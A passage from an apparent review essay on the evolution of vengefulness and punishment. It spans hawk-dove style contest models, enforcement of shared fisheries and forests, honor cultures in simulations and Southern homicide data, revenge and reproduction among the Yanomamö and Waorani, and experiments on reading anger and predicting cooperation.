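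*The influence of experience on contest assessment strategies* reports staged contests between pigs. Depending on the group, 37 to 74 percent of contests with a clear winner ended without a fight. In some, one pig bit the other once and the victim immediately retreated. In the pigs' second contests, about three quarters of unevenly matched pairs avoided a fight, compared with about half of evenly matched pairs, but the overall difference between the two kinds of pairs was only statistically suggestive. Still, a pig that retreats after one bite is not following a fixed rule of retaliation, and pigs seem to decide whether to fight partly by judging their chances of winning.

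### What an opponent has to see

A retaliator needs very little information because it responds to attacks it can see during the fight. It does not have to know whether its opponent is a hawk, a bully or a prober. A reciprocal type, by contrast, has to know its partner's preferences before either of them acts.

Mice and retaliators look the same until they are attacked, so an attacker can recognize a retaliator only by testing it. In the 1973 simulations, these tests lower the payoffs for both animals. Two retaliators get 29 each, but when a retaliator meets a prober, the retaliator gets 23.1 and the prober 26.9. If probers could see in advance which opponents would hit back, they could leave them alone and both sides would avoid the loss. Since the animals don't remember earlier contests, a retaliator must also prove itself again in each one.

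In the simulated contests, fighting back benefits a retaliator only if the attacker backs down. Compared with fleeing, it raises the retaliator's payoff by 37.6 against a bully but lowers it by 41.8 against a hawk. Ignoring probers, retaliators therefore do better than mice only where bullies outnumber hawks by at least ten to nine. Hawks never back down, so retaliation reduces their numbers over generations without deterring any individual hawk.

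Maynard Smith and Price saw that a visible temper could make tests unnecessary. The best response to a hawk is to retreat at once, so animals would gain by recognizing reckless opponents. A hawk that everyone recognized and avoided would gain 80 per contest, whereas an unrecognized hawk among retaliators loses 18.1. But then other animals would gain by faking rage, and opponents would learn to discount it. Maynard Smith and Price suggested that this might favor a form of madness that others could not fake. They gave as a possible example musth, a periodic state in male elephants when dark fluid runs down the face and other elephants keep away.

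Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, was more skeptical about revealing intentions. He considered displays in which neither animal can hurt the other and the one that persists longer wins. If the prize is worth 2 and an animal honestly announces that it will quit after losing 0.5, its opponent can outlast it and gain 1.5. Announcing that it will persist longer doesn't help either if opponents ignore the announcement and choose how long to continue at random. Maynard Smith concluded that selection acts against displays that reveal how long an animal will persist.

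The second part of this argument depends on opponents continuing to ignore honest announcements. An opponent using Maynard Smith's random rule loses about 0.53 on average against an animal committed to persisting until it has lost 2, while an opponent that leaves immediately loses nothing. If such commitments were common and impossible to fake, selection would favor opponents who heeded them. Faking is the harder problem, but Leimar and McNamara describe a model by Magnus Enquist in which a weakly motivated animal may lose by exaggerating, because a highly motivated opponent might attack it. More motivated birds tend to use stronger threats, but the models still don't closely match the long display sequences of many species.

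## Enforcers in models and case studies of shared resources

When someone takes too much from a shared fishery or forest, all its users lose a little. Anyone who punishes the offender therefore helps the others as well as herself, unlike a retaliator, which fights only the animal that attacks it. In *The Evolution of Social Norms in Common Property Resource Use*, Sethi and Somanathan (1996) ask whether people who punish overuse can survive in a population whose members copy whoever is doing best.

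### Overuse without punishment

In their game, n people each choose how much effort to put into harvesting. Someone who puts in effort x earns

x(A(X) − w),

where X is everyone's total effort, A(X) is the average harvest per unit of effort, and w is what that effort would earn elsewhere. A falls as X rises, so each extra hour of fishing lowers everybody's catch per hour.

Suppose 100 people share a fishery in which the net return, A(X) − w, is 4 − X/100 per hour:

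| Level of use | What defines it | Total hours | Net return per hour | Each person earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | The group's total earnings are highest | 200 | 2 | 4 |
| Nash | Nobody gains by changing her own hours | 396 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Open access | Newcomers keep arriving until there is nothing to gain | 400 | 0 | 0 |

At the efficient level, an extra hour earns the fisher who works it about 2. It also lowers the value of everyone's existing hours by 2 in total, but she bears only a hundredth of that loss, so she keeps fishing. If 10 people shared the same fishery, each would bear a tenth of the loss, and the total at the Nash equilibrium would be 364 hours.

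### Defectors, cooperators and enforcers

People can now punish each other after the harvest. Each punishment lowers the offender's payoff by δ and the punisher's by γ. As in the trust game, materialists never punish, so the threat of punishment deters nobody.

Sethi and Somanathan therefore replace calculating players with three fixed behaviors. Defectors put in a high effort, and cooperators and enforcers a low one. Each enforcer also punishes every defector once. If d is the share of defectors and e the share of enforcers, the material payoffs are:

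- Cooperators: low effort × (A − w)
- Defectors: high effort × (A − w) − δne
- Enforcers: low effort × (A − w) − γnd

In the fishery, let low effort be 2 hours and high effort 3 hours, with δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.02. Defectors then lose 10e to punishment, and enforcers lose 2d by punishing.

| Population | Cooperator earns | Defector earns | Enforcer earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% defectors, 40% enforcers | 3.90 | 1.85 | 3.80 |
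| 5% defectors, 10% enforcers | 3.90 | 4.85 | 3.80 |
| Nearly all defectors | 2.00 | 3.00 | 0.00 |

Under the replicator dynamics, defectors die out in the first population and spread in the second. Universal defection is always stable, because a lone enforcer would have to punish everyone else and a lone cooperator would catch less than the defectors.

A mix of cooperators and enforcers can also be stable. When almost everyone shows restraint, a defector gains 2 from her third hour. She comes out behind if 10e is greater than 2, so more than 20 percent of the community must be enforcers. In general, the enforcers' share must exceed the gain from defecting divided by δn. If that ratio is above 1, even a community of only enforcers cannot keep defectors out.

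The threshold does not depend on γ, because enforcers lose nothing when there is nobody to punish. But γ does affect how much defection a community can recover from. In the example, a community of enforcers recovers as long as fewer than 73 percent of its members start defecting. If punishing hurt the punisher as much as the offender, the limit would be 42 percent.

### How enforcement wears away

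Cooperators can displace enforcers in the same way that doves displace retaliators, by drift when nobody defects and by earning more when somebody does.

Suppose a community starts with 40 percent enforcers and 60 percent cooperators, and occasionally 1 percent of its members start defecting. The enforcers drive the defectors out but lose some payoff each time. The first episode lowers the enforcers' share by about a quarter of a percentage point. Later episodes lower it by more, because defectors last longer when fewer people punish them. After about 45 episodes the share is down to about 23 percent, and defectors take over. This happens slightly above the 20 percent threshold because the enforcers' share keeps falling while they punish.

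Sethi and Somanathan acknowledge that cooperation is not stable if the only newcomers are defectors, but they show that it can be if new enforcers keep appearing too. In their numerical example, newcomers continually replace a small fraction of a ten-person community and are equally likely to be cooperators, enforcers or defectors. At every replacement rate they tried, from 0.5 to 5 percent, one stable outcome had about 56 percent cooperators, 44 percent enforcers and less than 1 percent defectors. That share of enforcers is well above the example's threshold of about 20 percent. But the assumption that a third of newcomers will punish others even though it lowers their own payoff is generous, and the model does not explain why they would.

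### What tips a community into collapse

A community needs more enforcers when defection becomes more profitable or punishment less painful. If a higher price or better equipment raised the net return from 2 to 4 per hour, the threshold in the fishery would rise from 20 to 40 percent. Halving the harm from punishment would have the same effect. The harm might halve if people who used to depend on their neighbors' goodwill found friends and work elsewhere.

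A community with 30 percent enforcers would behave as before until the threshold passed 30 percent, and then cooperation would collapse quickly. If the price later fell back, cooperation would not return, because by then almost everyone would be a defector and universal defection is stable. Sethi and Somanathan point out that contact with outside markets often brings higher prices, new technology and ways to escape local sanctions at the same time. Higher wages elsewhere would reduce the temptation to overuse the resource, but they often come later.

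When users stop restraining their harvests, the damage to a shared resource can be permanent. The stock grows through natural replenishment and shrinks through harvesting. If harvesting stops being worthwhile while the stock can still recover, a smaller stock remains. If harvesting is still worthwhile when the stock is too small to recover, the resource may disappear.

The SES Library, an online collection of models at Arizona State University, has a working version with eight users. When each punishment takes 0.5 from a defector, defectors take over. With the regrowth rate in the library's code, the stock then settles at about 32 percent of its maximum. When each punishment takes 7, cooperators and enforcers prevail and the stock settles at about 44 percent.

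Sethi and Somanathan's main historical example is the forests of Kumaun in the Indian Himalayas. Before the British conquest in 1815, nearly all the forest belonged to one village or another, and custom limited its use. The colonial government took over vast areas between 1911 and 1917, which provoked mass protests and huge fires. In 1925 it reversed course and opened the oak forests to all residents of Kumaun. Villagers could now legally cut wood in other villages' former forests. By 1931 the conservator of forests wrote that the oak was "melting away in Kumaun like an iceberg on the equator."

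The speed of the collapse fits the model, and so does its cause, since the new law protected outsiders from local punishment. But the collapse would also fit a community of materialists who had held back only because they feared punishment. The case is better evidence that sanctions protected the forest than that a particular type of person imposed them.

### What people have to see

Enforcers must be able to see overuse and catch enough cases of it, though not every one. Some customs make overuse easier to see. Sethi and Somanathan mention that women in Kumaun who cut oak leaves for fodder are expected to leave a certain proportion on each branch, so the branch shows whether someone took too much.

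Defectors in the model do not need to recognize enforcers, because punishment lowers their earnings and fewer people then copy them. Defectors who thought ahead would need to know roughly how many of their neighbors punish, but not which ones, and nobody needs to know why they punish. An enforcer who enjoys revenge has the same effect as one who is protecting next year's catch. Enforcers also respond only to what people do, while the reciprocal types in Sethi and Somanathan's later work respond to what people are like.

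Visible vengefulness is much less useful when people share a resource than in the trust game, because someone who overfishes takes from everybody and cannot target only those who won't retaliate. An enforcer's reputation protects everyone else as much as it protects her, so it gives her no advantage over cooperators.

### Lobster territories in Maine

This changes if an offender can choose whom to harm, as lobster fishers in Maine can. They belong to harbor gangs, usually of 8 to 50 boats, and each gang claims its own stretch of water. Gangs warn intruders and then destroy their traps. Bangor Daily News' *Calming wild waters* (2010) put the cost of replacing 100 traps at well over $5,000. Because an intruder can go elsewhere, a gang known to defend its water may drive him into the water of a milder neighbor.

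The reputation that matters is the gang's, since the person who cuts the traps usually stays hidden. The anthropologist James Acheson told The Christian Science Monitor's *Backstory* that fog, darkness or a distance of 300 yards is enough to hide the cutting. In the same article, a lobster captain said of intruders that "they have to know you're serious." So an intruder learns that someone will punish him but not who, much as strangers in Friedman and Singh's account judge a person's vengefulness by her group.

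Punishment can also escalate. Victims of trap cutting often retaliate. Soundings' *Maine shooting has roots in a generations-old conflict* reports that a dispute over island families' legally baseless claims to fishing grounds appears to have contributed to a shooting on Matinicus Island. In Sethi and Somanathan's model, defectors never retaliate, so the losses from punishing stay predictable.

Sethi and Somanathan cite the fishery as a success because its average annual catch had shown no trend for 25 years and its catch per unit of effort had been stable. Waring and Acheson (2017), in *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine*, attribute the fishery's longer record of high catches to favorable ecology as well as to conservation laws and practices. Their history also shows that gangs kept outsiders out better than they restrained their own members. From the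 1950s, members of most gangs competed by setting more and more traps. Four islands agreed on trap limits in the 1970s, but most of the coast had none until after a 1995 state law. The model is about overuse within a community, so the fishery supports it less than the trap cutting suggests.

### What case studies can show about selection

The case studies weaken one explanation based on self-interest. Materialists might punish overuse because others would punish them if they didn't, and those others might do so because they would be punished in turn for letting the failure pass, and so on without end. Sethi and Somanathan find little field evidence for this. Some studies suggest that communities are unlikely to punish people who fail to punish, and Acheson explicitly rules out such punishment in Maine.

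Alternatively, people who will share a resource for decades may punish each other because they benefit in the long run. Sethi and Somanathan object that the theory of repeated games allows almost any pattern, including cooperation that comes and goes, whereas real communities tend to keep cooperating for a long time and rarely start again once they stop. Their model predicts this persistence, but it might also arise because people expect each other to go on as before, without any selection among types.

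To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to count the enforcers in a community, compare their earnings with those of people who leave the punishing to others, and see whom newcomers copy. The cases that Sethi and Somanathan cite describe customs, penalties and harvests instead.

Waring and Acheson look for selection between harbor gangs. Around 1960, fishers from upper Muscongus Bay began setting traps at the mouth of the bay, where other gangs fished. After years of trap cutting, the mouth became a mixed fishing area. Waring and Acheson treat this as an example of natural selection acting on groups, because an aggressive gang gained at its neighbors' expense. They found no direct evidence that gangs copied each other's tactics, though they think it extremely likely.

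Selection between gangs could favor enforcement even if it hurt the individuals who did it. Older men with high prestige often leave the risky work of enforcement to younger, "wilder" members and get better access to the preferred fishing areas. This looks like the advantage cooperators have over enforcers, although rank and age could also explain the better access.

### Experiments and willing punishers

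In the laboratory, researchers can remove the long-run benefits of punishing. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom 1998) describes experiments in which people repeatedly divided tokens between a shared resource and an alternative with a fixed return. When they could not communicate or punish, people with 10 tokens each earned 37 percent of the maximum available from the resource, and those with 25 tokens each earned −3 percent, slightly worse than the open-access result of zero.

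Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested communication, punishment and the two combined. According to Sethi and Somanathan, many participants punished overuse even though it cost them money, and participants who could talk beforehand sustained high levels of cooperation with or without punishment. The second result suggests that a group can do well without punishment.

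Talking may itself be a way to punish. Ostrom (2000) reports in *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms* that groups that meet face to face use the time to extract promises and scold people who fall short, and that they cooperate much more than groups that exchange promises by computer. Ostrom thinks one probable reason is that people can hear and see when someone is really angry. If so, visible anger also matters in a commons, though mainly as a penalty for what someone has already done.

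Ostrom explains these results with two types of people besides materialists. Conditional cooperators do their part as long as enough others do theirs, and willing punishers scold or penalize those who don't. The presence of punishers also explains why, in related experiments, people pay to punish low contributors even in the last round, when doing so can no longer improve how others treat them.

To explain how conditional cooperators and willing punishers survive, Ostrom draws on a trust game by Werner Güth and Hartmut Kliemt. In this game trustworthiness, like vengefulness, spreads when visible and dies out when hidden. A substantial share of trustworthy people can survive if others recognize them more accurately than by guessing. This explains the survival of conditional cooperators, whom others seek out, but not automatically that of willing punishers in a large group, because everyone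 benefits from the punishment whether or not they can identify the punishers.

Sethi and Somanathan's model does not show whether a taste for revenge could spread, because its enforcers inherit a behavior rather than a taste. Mankat (2024) describes the model in *Norms as a Solution to the Tragedy of the Commons* as the first to use the indirect evolutionary approach to study prosocial traits in a common-pool game. In this model, guilt and other people's disapproval discourage overuse, but restraint means giving up more when the resource is plentiful. As a result, a community can swing between everyone overusing the resource and nobody doing so, even if everyone believes overuse is wrong. But nobody in the model gives up anything to punish, so it does not show whether a taste for revenge could spread either.

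### Hired guards

Ostrom found that long-lasting commons seldom rely on volunteers to punish rule-breakers. Users take turns as monitors or hire them, and penalties start small and grow with repeated offenses. A first fine is often too low to make breaking the rule unprofitable, which in Sethi and Somanathan's model would let defectors spread. Ostrom argues that the fine works because the offender learns that people are watching, and the others learn that they are not the only ones following the rules.

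Breen and Tavoni, in *Guards vs Vigilantes*, compare users who punish each other with guards who stop harvesting and live on a tax. In the fishery described above, suppose guards replace the enforcers and the remaining users work the hours the guards no longer fish. A 20 percent tax reduces a defector's gain from an extra hour from 2 to 1.6, so guards can deter her if they make up 16 percent of the community, instead of 20 percent.

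Guards also avoid the slow decline in numbers that threatens enforcers, because the tax pays them even when nobody breaks the rules. If some guards quit, the rest share the same tax and each earns more, which makes the job more attractive. With no defectors, guards and users earn the same when the guards' share of the population equals the tax rate. A 20 percent tax therefore supports 20 percent guards, more than the 16 percent needed.

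Guards can also survive where they do no good. With a 10 percent tax, guards would make up 10 percent of a cooperative community. They would take 1 from a defector who gained 1.8 after tax, so defectors would spread. The community would end up with about 7 or 8 percent guards, who would punish constantly without deterring anyone. Everyone would then earn less than in a community of defectors without guards. Breen and Tavoni show that this outcome cannot last when users do the punishing themselves, because cooperators would earn more than enforcers.

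Their model assumes that everyone pays the tax. If people could avoid it, someone would have to punish those who did, and the original problem would recur with the tax. Sethi and Somanathan discuss a similar arrangement in Kumaun, where villagers paid watchmen from a voluntary fund. They argue that it can be stable if non-contributors are easy to identify and some contributors punish them. The watchmen then deal with overuse of the forest, but villagers must still enforce contributions to the fund themselves.

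## Honor cultures in simulations and in field data

In an honor culture, people answer insults and theft with violence to protect their reputations. Such a reputation can protect a herd because a herd, unlike a shared fishery, has an owner, so a thief can choose whom to rob and may pass over a man known for violence in favor of a milder one. Uskul, Cross and colleagues (2019) explain that men in these cultures had to be known for quick and aggressive retaliation to deter others from stealing from them.

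The usual explanation is that honor cultures arise where no third party enforces people's rights. *Psychocultural Mechanisms of the Propensity toward Criminal Homicide* (2017) traces the idea to John Shelton Reed, who noticed that the Southern counties with the most homicides around 1900 tended to be herding areas. Crops take many people to grow and are hard to steal in bulk, so farmers need their neighbors and have little to fear from thieves. A few people can steal a whole herd overnight, and where there is no government, the owner has nobody to complain to. He may fight over an insult because letting it pass would suggest that he would also let a theft pass.

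### A simulation with aggressors and police

Nowak, Gelfand and colleagues (2016), in *The Evolutionary Basis of Honor Cultures*, simulated this situation on a grid of 100 by 100 cells. Agents deal mostly with their 48 nearest neighbors. Each follows one of four strategies, which start with equal shares:

- Aggressive agents attack those who seem weaker than they are.
- Honor agents always fight back, even against someone stronger.
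- Rational agents fight back if they think they are stronger and otherwise surrender.
- Interest agents call the police.

Every agent has a strength, which conflict reduces and rest slowly restores, and a reputation. Everyone knows everyone else's reputation, but nobody can see strength, so agents choose whom to attack by reputation. An agent whose strength falls too low dies, and its replacement usually copies the strategy of one of its contacts. A challenge can end in five ways:

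| What happens | Challenger | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Target fights and wins | Loses reputation and much strength | Gains much reputation, loses some strength |
| Target fights and loses | Gains a little reputation, loses some strength | Gains some reputation, loses much strength |
| Target gives up | Gains more reputation than by winning | Loses reputation and a little strength |
| Target calls the police and they come | Loses reputation and the most strength | Loses more reputation than by giving up |
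| Target calls the police and they don't come | Gains the most reputation | Loses much reputation and much strength |

An honor agent therefore gains reputation even from a fight it loses, and an interest agent loses reputation even when the police rescue it.

The researchers varied the chance that the police come, from 0 to 100 percent, and the share of its maximum strength that an agent needs to survive, from 5 to 60 percent. When the police seldom come, honor and aggressive agents survive together, even in very harsh environments. When the police come more than half the time, both nearly disappear, and interest and rational agents replace them.

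A small example shows why the police matter. Suppose that fighting back lowers a target's strength by 3 on average, while calling the police lowers it by 6 if they don't come and not at all if they do. In a single challenge, calling is better if the police come more than half the time. But callers look like easy victims. If aggressors challenge them twice as often as they challenge honor agents, calling is better only if the police come more than three quarters of the time. Effective police also weaken aggressors, and a fierce reputation has little value when there are hardly any aggressors to deter.

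Nowak and colleagues did two further runs that isolate what honor agents contribute. In the first, they left honor agents out, and only aggressors survived under weak policing. In the second, they fixed each agent's reputation at its starting level, so honor agents still fought back but other agents could not learn that they did. Honor agents almost died out, and aggressors took over. This second run is the simulated counterpart of hidden vengefulness in the trust game.

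The result depends on generous assumptions about reputation. The model assumes that everyone learns of every fight immediately and without error, and that a brave defeat improves a reputation. It also has no strategic imitators like the materialist chain store. An agent that fought back when young and gave in when it had little left to protect might outcompete the honor agents.

### Why honor depends on aggression

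When the police came only 5 percent of the time, the population went through cycles. Aggressors spread first, and then clusters of honor agents formed at the edges of the aggressors' territory and pushed inward. Once few aggressors remained, rational agents displaced the honor agents, because rational agents avoided fights they would probably lose. Aggressors could then spread again. Doves gradually reduce the share of retaliators in the hawk-dove game in a similar way.

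Nowak and colleagues compare the cycle to the Lotka–Volterra equations for predators and prey, with aggressors as the prey. If A is the number of aggressors and H the number of honor agents, the equations are

growth rate of A = r − sH, and growth rate of H = uA − m.

Here r is how fast aggressors would spread without honor agents, m is how fast honor agents would decline without aggressors, s is how strongly honor agents affect aggressors, and u is how strongly aggressors affect honor agents. The numbers of honor agents (H) and aggressors (A) stay constant when H = r/s and A = m/u, which are also their averages over a full cycle. Making aggression more profitable raises r, so in the long run it increases the average number of honor agents and leaves the average number of aggressors unchanged. The simulation follows these equations only loosely because it has two other strategies, but its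 honor agents also cannot thrive without aggressors.

Some of the same researchers later found a similar dependence on less principled types in a model where opportunists make it possible for strong reciprocators to spread (Hernandez, Cohen and colleagues, 2022).

### When a reputation for fighting is worth having

*Reputation and the evolution of conflict* (McElreath, 2003) extended the hawk-dove game with a strategy that takes an opponent's reputation into account. The strategy does well when the prize is large compared with the harm from losing a fight, when communities are stable and when reputations are well known. It can make people more willing to fight while reducing the number of fights.

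A simplified calculation shows why these conditions matter. Suppose a woman always fights for a prize worth V, wins half her fights and suffers an injury worth C when she loses. After her first fight she expects n more contests. In each, her opponent has heard about her with probability r and gives way, and otherwise they fight. If she always yielded, she would get nothing. Fighting is better for her if

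n[rV + (1 − r)(V − C)/2] > (C − V)/2.

With V = 2 and C = 4, this condition becomes n(3r − 1) > 1. If half her opponents have heard about her, she needs more than two later contests to make up for the first fight. If only a third have heard, no number of contests is enough. If injuries are worse (C = 10), she needs about three later contests even when nine in ten opponents have heard. In that case she is always willing to fight, but after the first contest she has to fight only one time in ten.

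The calculation assumes that opponents find out about her. Berger and De Silva (2021), in *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information*, point out that this takes effort, and that deterrence is never evolutionarily stable if learning a reputation lowers the challenger's payoff even slightly. If every defender retaliates, challengers gain nothing by checking reputations, so they stop, like the honest people in Frank's model who stop checking their partners. Defenders who don't retaliate can then spread unnoticed. Berger and De Silva find that deterrence can still evolve under some conditions, but it breaks down when challengers have rich information about a defender's past actions.

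### Homicide in the American South

Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen made the best-known case for honor cultures in *Culture of Honor* (1996). They combined accounts of herding societies around the world with census and crime records from the United States. Those records show high homicide rates in the South, especially the rural South. According to *Honour across borders* (2025), the South has historically had more homicides that grew out of arguments, the kind one would expect where people care about their reputations.

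*The role of honour in interpersonal, intrapersonal and intergroup processes* (2022) reviews experiments in which Cohen and others insulted men from the South and the North, and the Southerners responded more aggressively. These results don't show that the Southerners' aggression deterred anyone from bothering them.

The link to herding is weaker. Grosjean (2014), in *A History of Violence*, notes that earlier studies struggled to tie homicide firmly to any single factor, whether ecological conditions, particular groups of settlers or social organization. She also found that counties with more sheep and hogs per person in 1840 did not have more homicides later. Livestock made a difference only in the South, and only in combination with settlers from particular places.

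Those settlers were Scots and Scots-Irish, mostly from Ulster, the Scottish Highlands and the Anglo-Scottish border, where the state had been weak for centuries. Grosjean compared their share of the population in the 1790 census with homicide rates in 2000–2007 for 147 counties, 39 of them in the Deep South. Grosjean controlled for income, education, inequality, racial composition and the number of slaves in 1790.

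In the Deep South, counties where these settlers' share was one percentage point higher have 17 percent more homicides today and 25 percent more homicides by white offenders. These differences are large, but one percentage point is almost a third of the settlers' average share there. When Grosjean compared only counties in the same state, the differences fell to 12 and 18 percent, and the 12 percent figure was statistically weak. In the North, counties with more of these settlers did not have more homicides.

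Several checks support the idea that the Scots-Irish settlers' culture matters. German settlers arrived at about the same time and for similar reasons, but a larger German share isn't linked to homicide in the same way. In the Deep South, a larger Scots-Irish share goes with more killings between acquaintances, but not with more robberies or drunkenness offenses. Grosjean also found similar results when she predicted where the Scots-Irish had settled from the distance to Shallow Ford, a river crossing on their route south. The crossing is undeveloped today, so distance to it is unlikely to affect crime in other ways.

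The pattern also fits the simulation's main prediction about police. Grosjean measured the strength of early institutions by a county's age and its newspapers per person in 1840. Age mattered because a new county had no sheriff, court or jail of its own. In an average county, one percentage point more Scots-Irish settlers is associated with 18 percent more homicides. In a hypothetical county with the lowest age and the fewest newspapers per person in the data, the increase is 54 percent. In the oldest county with the most newspapers per person, more Scots-Irish settlers are associated with fewer homicides.

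Weak institutions alone were not associated with more violence. Selection may therefore have preserved an honor culture that settlers brought, but been unable to create one from nothing within two centuries. This is consistent with the simulation, in which a quarter of the agents follow the honor strategy from the start. The effect has also shrunk by about 3.4 percent a year since 1980, a rate that would halve it in 20 years. Grosjean cautions that she could not fully rule out other links between early institutions and crime today.

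Homicide rates are an awkward measure of whether vengefulness benefits avengers, because the benefit comes from deterring wrongs. The records list the men who died fighting, but not the herds that thieves left alone for fear of the owner. A high homicide rate could also mean either that there are many avengers or that people are bad at recognizing them.

### Herding and revenge around the world

Cao, Enke and colleagues (2025), in *Herding, Armed Conflict, and a Culture of Honor*, looked for the same connection across societies. They found that descendants of herders have more armed conflicts, including civil wars, and are more likely to take part in retaliatory conflicts. Revenge is also more prominent in their survey answers and historical folklore. UCLA Anderson Review gives Romania and the Philippines as examples of countries with little history of herding and little inclination to take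 revenge today.

The folklore suggests that the attitudes are not simply a response to recent wars. But the descendants of herders may differ from other people in other ways, such as living in drier places with weaker governments. The worldwide pattern is also hard to reconcile with Grosjean's finding that livestock alone did not predict homicide in American counties. Herding may take many generations to shape a culture, and those counties may have been settled too recently.

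The persistence of these attitudes also does not show that they still benefit anyone. Children may learn to value revenge from their parents long after the family has stopped herding. People may also imitate men admired for their ferocity, which could spread an honor culture even where it lowers its members' chances of surviving and having children.

### A test of deterrence in German schools

Windzio and Baier (2023) tested deterrence more directly in *Honor in the Wild*, using surveys of 26,284 pupils, mostly about 15 years old, in 1,365 school classes in Lower Saxony. Pupils said how much they agreed with various statements, for example that a real man hits anyone who insults his family. Sixteen percent reported that they had hit, kicked or extorted another pupil in the previous semester.

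Windzio and Baier started from the prober-retaliator, a strategy in the 1973 animal simulation that attacks now and then to find out who won't hit back. If most classmates would retaliate, even pupils who approve of violence should hold back from probing. The results partly fit this prediction. In classes with weak honor norms, pupils with strong honor norms were 7.9 percentage points more likely to have been violent than pupils with weak ones. The difference was 5.8 points in classes with strong honor norms.

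Honor still made classes more violent overall. In the model, 27 percent of pupils would be violent if their own honor score and their class's average were both as high as the highest class average in the data. Deterrence would bring the rate back down to 16 percent only if both scores were more than two and a half times that high, far beyond anything in the survey. Another failed prediction was that classes with a mix of vengeful and peaceful pupils would be more violent because bullies could find easy victims there.

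The smaller difference in high-honor classes is modest evidence of deterrence. It was no longer statistically significant when Windzio and Baier looked only at boys and controlled for other influences, such as violence at home. They also measured the attacks pupils made, not the ones they suffered, so the study does not show whether classmates left vengeful pupils alone.

### Whether avengers leave more children

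The evolutionary models concern reproduction, which a few anthropologists have tried to measure. In 1988 Napoleon Chagnon published *Life Histories, Blood Revenge, and Warfare in a Tribal Population*, about the Yanomamö of the Amazon, who often raid other villages to avenge a killing. A man who has taken part in a killing goes through a purification ritual and becomes an *unokai*, so his neighbors know what he has done. Chagnon compared 137 *unokai* with 243 other men and found that the *unokai* had more than twice as many wives and an average of 4.9 children, compared with 1.6 for the others.

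The anthropologist Brian Ferguson and others objected that the *unokai* were also older. More than half of them were over 40, compared with about a fifth of the other men. Chagnon had reported results by age, and they show how much this matters:

| Age | Average children of *unokai* | Average children of other men |
|---|---|---|
| 20–24 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| 25–30 | 1.57 | 0.86 |
| 31–40 | 2.83 | 2.02 |
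| Over 40 | 6.99 | 4.19 |

If both groups had the same mix of ages, the *unokai* would average about 3.5 children and the others 2.1, so the advantage would shrink from three times as many children to about two thirds more. Some *unokai* were also headmen, who tend to have several wives for other reasons.

A more serious problem is that Chagnon compared only living men. His figures left out killers who had already died in revenge attacks, and who therefore had less time to have children. If some *unokai* die at about 30 with 1.57 children, the rest go on to have 6.99, and all other men survive to have 4.19, about half of the *unokai* would have to die young to cancel out their advantage. That is a lot even in a violent society, but smaller losses would still reduce the advantage considerably.

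Stephen Beckerman and colleagues avoided part of this problem in *Life histories, blood revenge, and reproductive success among the Waorani of Ecuador* (2009). Waorani feuds were even deadlier than those of the Yanomamö until missionaries helped end them. The researchers interviewed 121 elders about raids and relatives, including people who had died, and assembled complete raiding histories for 95 warriors. The more aggressive warriors did not have more wives or children than the milder ones, and by some measures they had fewer surviving children. The researchers suggested that the timing of revenge raids might explain the contrast with the Yanomamö, since a warrior needs some peace between raids to benefit from his reputation.

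Both studies compare men by what they did, but a man may join a raid because he wants revenge, because he is strong, or because his relatives expect it. The comparison can also miss benefits that killers share with their neighbors. If enemies avoid a whole village because some of its men are known avengers, the men who stayed at home are safer too. Their children then make the avengers look less successful by comparison, even if the avengers' reputation helped keep those children alive.

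## Laboratory tests of whether anger is readable and whether punishers gain

Laboratory experiments avoid some of the limits of field records because researchers can test separately the three parts of the claim that visible vengefulness is advantageous: that people can tell who would punish them, that they give way to such people, and that the punishers gain overall.

### Reading a stranger's readiness to punish

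*Predictably Angry* (van Leeuwen, Noussair and colleagues, 2014) is the closest test of whether people can judge a stranger's temper before provoking it. The researchers photographed and filmed 131 students in Tilburg before telling them that they would be responders in an ultimatum game over €9. Proposers could offer €5 or €2. All 62 responders offered €5 accepted. Of the 69 offered €2, 20 rejected it, giving up €2 to deprive the proposer of €7.

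In Amsterdam, 304 other people then looked at pairs of responders, one who had rejected the low offer and one who had accepted it, and earned money for picking the rejecter. They picked correctly 54.8 percent of the time from photos of neutral faces and 51.7 percent of the time from short silent videos. The video result is not reliably better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. The journal version, *Predictably angry* (2018), reports that people did 10 percent better than guessing with photos, which is also about 55 percent correct.

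Observers were more accurate, at 61.8 percent, when the rejecter was among the angriest quarter of responders. But software had measured anger at the low offer for only 25 of the 69 responders. The researchers estimated the others' anger from facial asymmetry, the trait that best predicted anger among the 25. Observers also tended to pick the more asymmetric face, so the higher accuracy, which is based on seven rejecters, may reflect only that tendency.

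Someone who always picked the more asymmetric face would have been right 69 percent of the time, so observers missed much of the available information. But the researchers found this rule using the same faces they tested it on, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

Observers could not tell who would refuse in a "cold" version of the game, in which responders stated in advance which offers they would accept; their accuracy was 50.5 percent. If faces reveal anything, it seems to be a hot temper rather than a considered policy of refusing bad offers. That fits Frank's theory, in which anger both commits people to act and is visible to others. But the responders did not yet know about the game and had no reason to look fierce, so the experiment doesn't test whether observers can detect mimics.

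### Predicting cooperation and spotting lies

Experiments on cooperation do give people a reason to deceive. In *The evolution of one-shot cooperation*, Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993) had 99 students talk in groups of three for 30 minutes, knowing that each would then play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with the other two. They could promise to cooperate, but the promises were not binding. Each student predicted what both partners would do. Of the partners expected to cooperate, 81 percent did. Of those expected to defect, 57 percent did, although only 26 percent of all decisions were defections. About 76 percent of the 198 predictions were right, compared with 65 percent if predictions had been unrelated to behavior.

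Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, ran three similar studies and pooled them with the original and two other replications, totaling 702 participants. The odds that someone predicted cooperation were about 2.2 times as high for a partner who later cooperated as for one who later defected. The plausible range is wide, from 1.3 to 3.6, and one of the six studies found no accuracy. That study had the largest groups, which may have given people less chance to assess each other.

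People seem to need to know what they are looking for in order to spot defectors. In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013) let 105 students chat for ten minutes before revealing that they would play a Prisoner's Dilemma. The students predicted 109 of 206 decisions correctly, compared with 108 expected by chance. Most expected their partner to do what they had just done themselves. In *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, participants even turned down would-be cooperators more often than would-be defectors, which surprised the researchers.

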